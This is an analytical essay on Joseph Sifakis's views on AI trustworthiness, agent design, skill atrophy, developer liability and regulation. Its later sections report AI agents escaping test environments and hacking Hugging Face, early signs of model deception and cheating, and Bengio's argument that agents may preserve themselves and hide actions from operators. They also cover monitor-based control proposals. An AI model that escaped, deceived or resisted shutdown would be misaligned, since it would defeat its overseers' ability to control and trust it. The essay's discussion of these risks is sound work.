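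His proposed agent has a central long-term memory that holds its goals and abilities, the norms it must obey, the values by which it ranks outcomes, and its current picture of the world and itself. Three modules read and update this memory. Two of them, the perception and reactive modules, do the work that Sifakis had earlier divided among perception, reflection, goal management and planning. The third, the proactive module, monitors the agent's own condition.

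If a car's battery falls below 15%, for instance, the proactive module lists options such as charging station A, station B or the depot. It discards any that the car can't reach or the norms forbid, and picks the best remaining one according to the stored values. The reactive module then drives the car there.

Getting the right facts out of such a memory is hard. Sifakis says language models translate plain-language requests into database queries with less than 90% accuracy. At 90%, the chance of getting ten queries right in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if nothing catches the errors. If software could detect every failed query and retry it once, with an independent 90% chance of success, each query would succeed 99% of the time and all ten would succeed about 90% of the time. But failures are hard to detect, because a query can run normally and still return the wrong customer's records.

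For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis wants about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in roughly 11,400 years of operation, and says AI components can't achieve this. Human drivers don't achieve it either. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles comes to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is 33 times his limit without counting nonfatal crashes. A machine that drove only as well as a person would therefore pass the replacement test but fail this standard. Sifakis doesn't say which should apply.

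The paper's main new claim is that an agent's trustworthiness depends on how it uses its knowledge as well as on what it does. If an agent says the Earth is flat, an observer can't tell whether it is lying or mistaken. In his notation, agent x is dishonest about a statement p if

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p),

that is, if x asserts p and knows that p is false. Similarly, a car that runs a red light may not know the rule, or may know it and put another goal first. The distinction matters to an engineer, who would add the missing rule in one case and change the priorities in the other. An inspector could settle the question by reading the agent's memory, but Sifakis says current AI systems don't give that kind of access. In July 2023 he had called the debate about such "human-centric" properties "bogus and irrational", because no test of outward behaviour could decide it.

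He uses the driving test to explain why behaviour is not enough. An examiner watches a learner for a short time and takes much else for granted, such as the learner's understanding of what other drivers intend. With a machine, even simple inferences from one test to another can fail. Sifakis cites simulations he ran with three colleagues on four open autopilots, in which success in a difficult situation did not guarantee success in an easier one with fewer vehicles nearby. This is the best evidence in his argument because it is a measured result.

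The readable memory solves only part of the problem because, like the distance rule in a hybrid design, it depends on accurate perception. If the network classifies a red light as green, the inspector finds no broken norm in the agent's reasoning. Sifakis presents using explicit knowledge to make up for weak safety guarantees as a possible approach, not a proven solution.

### Strong at breaking, weak at building?

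On 20 October 2026, Sifakis spoke at a conference on sustainability. According to 蒋 (2026), in *图灵奖得主斯发基斯：AI自我演化叙事的背后，是公司利益与责任规避*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Jiemian, he conceded that agents were advancing quickly, surpassed people at some tasks and showed signs of improving themselves. He also acknowledged that they could write their own goals and occasionally escaped from test environments. He still thought that full autonomy was far off and that talk of self-evolving AI served the companies' interests. He said agents were good at finding counterexamples and security holes but failed in everyday situations, in running a business and in other real-world uses, a contrast he called a "break-build asymmetry".

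There is good reason to expect something like it, because a builder must close every hole and an attacker needs only one. Model checking has the same imbalance, since a single path to a bad state refutes a design but a proof of safety has to cover every path. Attackers can also tell when an attack has worked, whereas faults in a new system may go unnoticed for years.

A day later he told 吴 that agents working together may be better than people at finding holes in complex digital infrastructure. His concession that agents show signs of improving themselves counts against the other half of the claim. Improving an AI system is building work, so these agents can't be weak at every kind of building work. In the September paper, Sifakis also names AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves geometry theorems. A neural network suggests points and lines to add to the diagram, and a symbolic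 engine works out what follows from them. A proof is also something built, and it must have no gaps. But AlphaGeometry works in a narrow domain with exact rules, and it combines a neural network with explicit logic, as Sifakis recommends.

The paper relies on market research for its claim that agents are weak in business. It cites the research firm Forrester, which found in 2026 that about three-quarters of companies were adopting agents but only a tiny minority ran them in real production. One explanation in the paper is that a company may see an agent succeed in a controlled test but be unable to verify its work on live data. That would keep the company from using even an agent that worked well, so low use is weak evidence of low ability. The paper also cites a forecast by Gartner, another research firm, that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.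 This is weak evidence too, because Gartner's reasons include cost and unclear business value as well as poor risk controls.

Building may well be harder for agents than breaking, but "weak at building" is too broad a description of their digital work. How well they build probably depends largely on whether software can check the result. It can check a geometry proof, for example, but not a business decision.

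His claim about the physical world needs separate evidence. The September paper says that today's agents can book a restaurant table or summarise a document but fail when the physical world behaves unpredictably. Those modest examples are hard to reconcile with his statement in October that agents already surpass people at some tasks. The claim about physical failure is more plausible, but Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are a large exception, because a city street is not a controlled environment. Success at digital tasks is poor evidence about physical ones, because a program can discard a thousand failed proofs and lose only computing time, while a car that misjudges a pedestrian can't try again.

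## What dangers does he stress, and who should answer for them?

Sifakis thinks the most immediate danger of AI is that people will stop thinking for themselves. In a podcast interview, Decoded's *The Man Who Proved Systems Could Be Trusted*, he separates technological risks, which arise when someone trusts an unsafe system, from systemic risks, which build up as a society uses AI for years. The systemic risk that worries him most is dependence, which he expects to cause "some atrophy of our cognitive capabilities" and to make people think more alike. His Athens slides of March 2026 list concentration, understanding and creativity among the abilities at risk.

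He had said much the same to Li and colleagues in December 2025. In their paraphrase, people who delegate decisions to AI out of laziness or convenience risk weakening human judgment, free will and responsibility. A student who leaves homework to AI is like an athlete who lets a machine run in their place.

The comparison fits school well, because a student writes an essay on *Hamlet* for the practice and nobody needs the essay itself. It fits paid work less well, because the result matters there. A courier who takes a van instead of running will get less fit but deliver the parcels sooner.

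### What AI does to learning

Experiments support Sifakis's view of homework, but the design of the AI tool matters a great deal. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with their usual books, with an ordinary chatbot, or with one that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with books, but 17% worse in an exam without AI. Students with the hints did 127% better in practice, but only about as well as the book group in the exam.

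Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, did find a benefit. Their 194 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class on the same material, and in less time. However, the students took the tests right after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they remembered months later.

Adults can also learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than people who had it write the code.

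The best evidence of atrophy, as opposed to slower learning, comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the drop.

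Sifakis told Decoded that misused AI can act like a drug, especially on young people who use it for homework, and that the law should regulate it as it does alcohol and tobacco. The studies better support a rule about how school software behaves. In Turkey, the harm depended on whether the chatbot gave away the answers, whereas alcohol harms teenagers in any form. An age limit would have taken away the Harvard tutor along with the ordinary chatbot.

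Constantinos Daskalakis, a Greek computer scientist at MIT, shares the worry about dependence. In June 2026 he said that AI could raise productivity considerably but make people "more foolish" if they used it uncritically, according to the Greek magazine LiFO.

None of these studies measured free will or responsibility. But losing a skill affects responsibility, because a doctor who no longer spots growths can't tell when a system misses them, even though she signs the report. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Each decision to delegate a task may be sensible, but together these decisions can leave people with formal authority and no effective control.

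### Is unpredictability an excuse?

Sifakis doesn't think dependence excuses developers. In October 2026 he argued to 吴 that someone must answer for a cyberattack by an AI system, just as the law can hold a person to account for carrying one out. In his view, the developer cannot avoid responsibility by claiming that the system acted on its own, was too clever or behaved unpredictably.

The argument depends on two premises that Sifakis doesn't state in the interview. One is that a court can't usefully punish a program or make it pay damages. The other is that people who choose to run a risk they can't control should answer for the harm it causes. The law applies the second premise to dangerous animals. A zoo whose tiger escapes can't defend itself by saying that tigers are unpredictable, because that is why the law holds the zoo to a strict standard.

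His conclusion about unpredictability follows from those premises, but they don't show that the developer alone should be liable. Someone else may order an agent to attack a hospital, or remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. According to 钛媒体's *Turing Award Winner Joseph Sifakis Warns Against Myth of Intelligence* (2025), an English summary of his interview with the Chinese outlet EduGuide, he cited a more ordinary case, accidents in which drivers of Xiaomi cars fell asleep while relying on assisted driving. The drivers had a duty to watch the road, but a manufacturer that can expect drivers to doze off has a duty to design for it.

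European law only partly matches his position. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. But the manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is close to the excuse Sifakis rejects. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company could not use it if an agent damaged its servers.

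Fortunato raises a harder objection. Liability rules depend on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, but when thousands of interactions between agents combine to cause the harm, there may be no single action to identify. This is less of a problem when one company runs all the agents, since a court can hold the company responsible without knowing which agent did what. It is serious when, for example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from different developers together crash a market, though each behaved acceptably on its own.

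### Company warnings and the call to slow down

Sifakis also distrusts the companies' own warnings. He told 吴 that AI firms may be putting pressure on the public and governments when they show off how well their agents can find security holes and organise attacks. He called this *yaoxie*, a Chinese word for coercion by threat. At the sustainability conference a day earlier, 蒋 heard him say that talk of self-evolving AI gives companies an excuse to deploy systems beyond safe limits, and that developers are partly trying to escape responsibility.

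A warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to gain, as when a maker of smoke alarms warns about fires. The company's interest is a good reason to check the warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false, and Sifakis himself grants that the risk of cyberattacks is real. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents under test got onto the internet in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident. California sued OpenAI over it, so it is hard to see it as advertising.

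His complaint about the term "self-evolution" is stronger, because word choice can shift blame. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly objects to the word "rogue" because it describes software as if it were a person and obscures other issues. Saying "the agents went rogue" leaves out the people who wrote the test and set up the computers it ran on.

But warnings are a risky way for a company to avoid liability, because a developer that has told the public its agents might break out of a test can hardly tell a court that the breakout was unforeseeable. California's case depends on foreseeability. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A ruling for California would support Sifakis's view that developers must answer for what their agents do, but it would not test his stricter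 claim that they must answer even for what they could not foresee.

Sifakis told 吴 that the real problem is who bears responsibility, and that slowing technical progress is not the way to make AI safe. He was responding to growing calls for a slowdown, some from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to "pace the frontier". Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a sign of concern that safety work is falling behind.

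A government doesn't seem to have to choose between the two, since speed limits and liability for crashes work together on the roads. Sifakis's other premises also imply a kind of slowdown. He says that nobody should use a system that is not safe enough, and he thinks nobody can currently guarantee AI for critical tasks. Applied strictly, those two statements would keep AI out of much of medicine, transport and the power supply. He is consistent if he means that research should continue at full speed while use waits. But OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, so a rule about use would not have stopped them, and governments would need rules for research as well.

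### Who should judge whether a system is safe?

Sifakis wanted public regulation of software before ChatGPT existed. At a 2022 panel in Heidelberg, covered in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Three Laureates Walk on a Stage… and Start Debating Technology*, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf worried about leaving private companies with all the responsibility for everyday devices, such as a camera whose maker has vanished and whose software nobody updates. Sifakis argued that states and international agencies should regulate such devices.

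In a June 2025 interview with EduGuide, Sifakis said hospitals and transport should not use AI without internationally accepted safety standards. He called self-certification fundamentally flawed where lives are at risk, a criticism he had made of Tesla in 2019. In October 2026 he told 吴 that regulators must be independent, and that evaluation bodies set up by AI companies don't count as independent.

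Part of the reason is money. He told Decoded that a flight controller must fail less than once in a billion hours, a rocket about once in a million even with astronauts aboard, and ordinary software once in ten thousand. He said that making a system ten times as reliable can cost a thousand times as much. That ratio can't hold over the whole range, because flight control would then cost 10¹⁵ times as much as ordinary software. But even a much smaller increase would tempt a company to stop early and declare its product safe.

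An independent assessor has no such motive to bias a safety judgment, but still needs evidence for it. Showing by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, at 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single system. Aviation engineers can instead rely on mathematical models of the controller, but Sifakis says nobody can extract such a model from a large neural network.

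At the October conference he criticised the United States for rejecting regulation in favour of self-regulation and the market, and said China and the EU were trying to prevent harm. This contrast is too simple. The EU's AI Act lets makers assess their own compliance for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring and marking exams. China requires a security assessment before companies launch chatbots that could influence public opinion, but its criteria cover political content as well as safety. California's suit shows that an American state can act against a developer under existing laws. Sifakis works in Shenzhen and advises a Chinese ride-hailing company, so his praise of China deserves the same scrutiny he gives the companies' warnings.

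In his Athens slides, Sifakis asks for more than safety testing. He wrote that states are losing power as private companies take over the infrastructure for managing knowledge, and that military advantage is coming to depend more on quick decisions than on destructive force. Responsibility for those decisions then passes from people to machines. He also expanded his rule about matching reliability to criticality, adding that people should be able to step in safely when a machine fails. Military competition makes that safeguard harder to maintain. If a system decides every 50 milliseconds and an officer needs two seconds to react, the system makes 40 decisions before the officer can object.

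In the slides, he also repeats his complaint about "human-centric" properties, saying that research on "responsible", "aligned" or "ethical" AI lacks scientific rigour. In July 2026 he discussed AI and the role of philosophers with Γούναρης.

### The case for losing control

In the Decoded interview, Sifakis again dismissed the idea of machines dominating people as a myth, and said famous people spread it for marketing and to make technology's victory seem inevitable. The best-known argument for taking loss of control seriously doesn't depend on either motive.

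Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, warns in a talk that AI agents may try to preserve themselves, deceive people and escape human control (Bengio, 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*). The usual reasoning is that an agent is more likely to reach almost any goal if nobody switches it off. An agent that plans well may therefore protect itself, and hide what it is doing if its operators would object. For this to happen, nobody has to program it with a wish to survive, and it doesn't have to be cleverer than people at everything.

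Bengio thinks evidence of the dangers has begun to appear. He said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article mentions early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's ability to detect what situation it is in). In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), he called recent cybersecurity incidents a preview of losing control. In October he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies, so his warnings are hardly marketing for them. Landymore's *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (2026) reports that two of the researchers known as the godfathers of AI signed a letter that same month asking for an international body to set containment measures.

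Daskalakis, a former chair of the Greek government's advisory committee on AI, gave an interview on the subject in September 2026. HuffPost Greece ran it under a headline saying that the danger of people losing control of AI is real. The iefimerida headline was narrower, saying that the risk of unpredictable or unwanted behaviour is already real. Sofokleousin reported that he separated hypothetical scenarios from immediate threats such as autonomous agents and cyberattacks. The narrower version is quite close to the position of Sifakis, who accepts that agents occasionally escape from test environments.

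The two sides disagree mainly about the cause. On Sifakis's view, the incidents come from companies running systems they have not made safe, whereas on Bengio's, even careful companies will have trouble because the behaviour comes from pursuing goals. Kapoor and Narayanan mention incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so one careless company can't be the whole explanation. But both companies train their agents in similar ways, and Sifakis could reply that the method itself is unsafe. Bengio's evidence also supports Sifakis in one respect, because if a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

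Bengio and Sifakis also propose overlapping remedies. Bengio wants AI that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals, and would use it to monitor AI agents. Sifakis and Harel would also have a trusted monitor oversee an untrusted system, but they want the monitor to be simple enough to verify. Bengio's monitor would probably be a large trained network, so someone would have to establish that it was trustworthy.

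### Harm that no court can repair

Liability works best when the developer can pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of an accident that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It would lose money on a safeguard costing $2 billion a year, even though the safeguard would be well worth it for society. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover this one. Money also can't bring back the dead, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to award damages.

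For harm on that scale, Sifakis has to rely on his other demand, that an independent body judge a system before anyone uses it. AI companies have recently moved a little in that direction. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

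These evaluators are outsiders, so they are better than the company-run bodies Sifakis objects to. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed on the terms with them, and although the evaluators can publish a warning, they can't block a release. A bank, by contrast, must accept examiners, and a banking regulator can order it to stop doing something dangerous.
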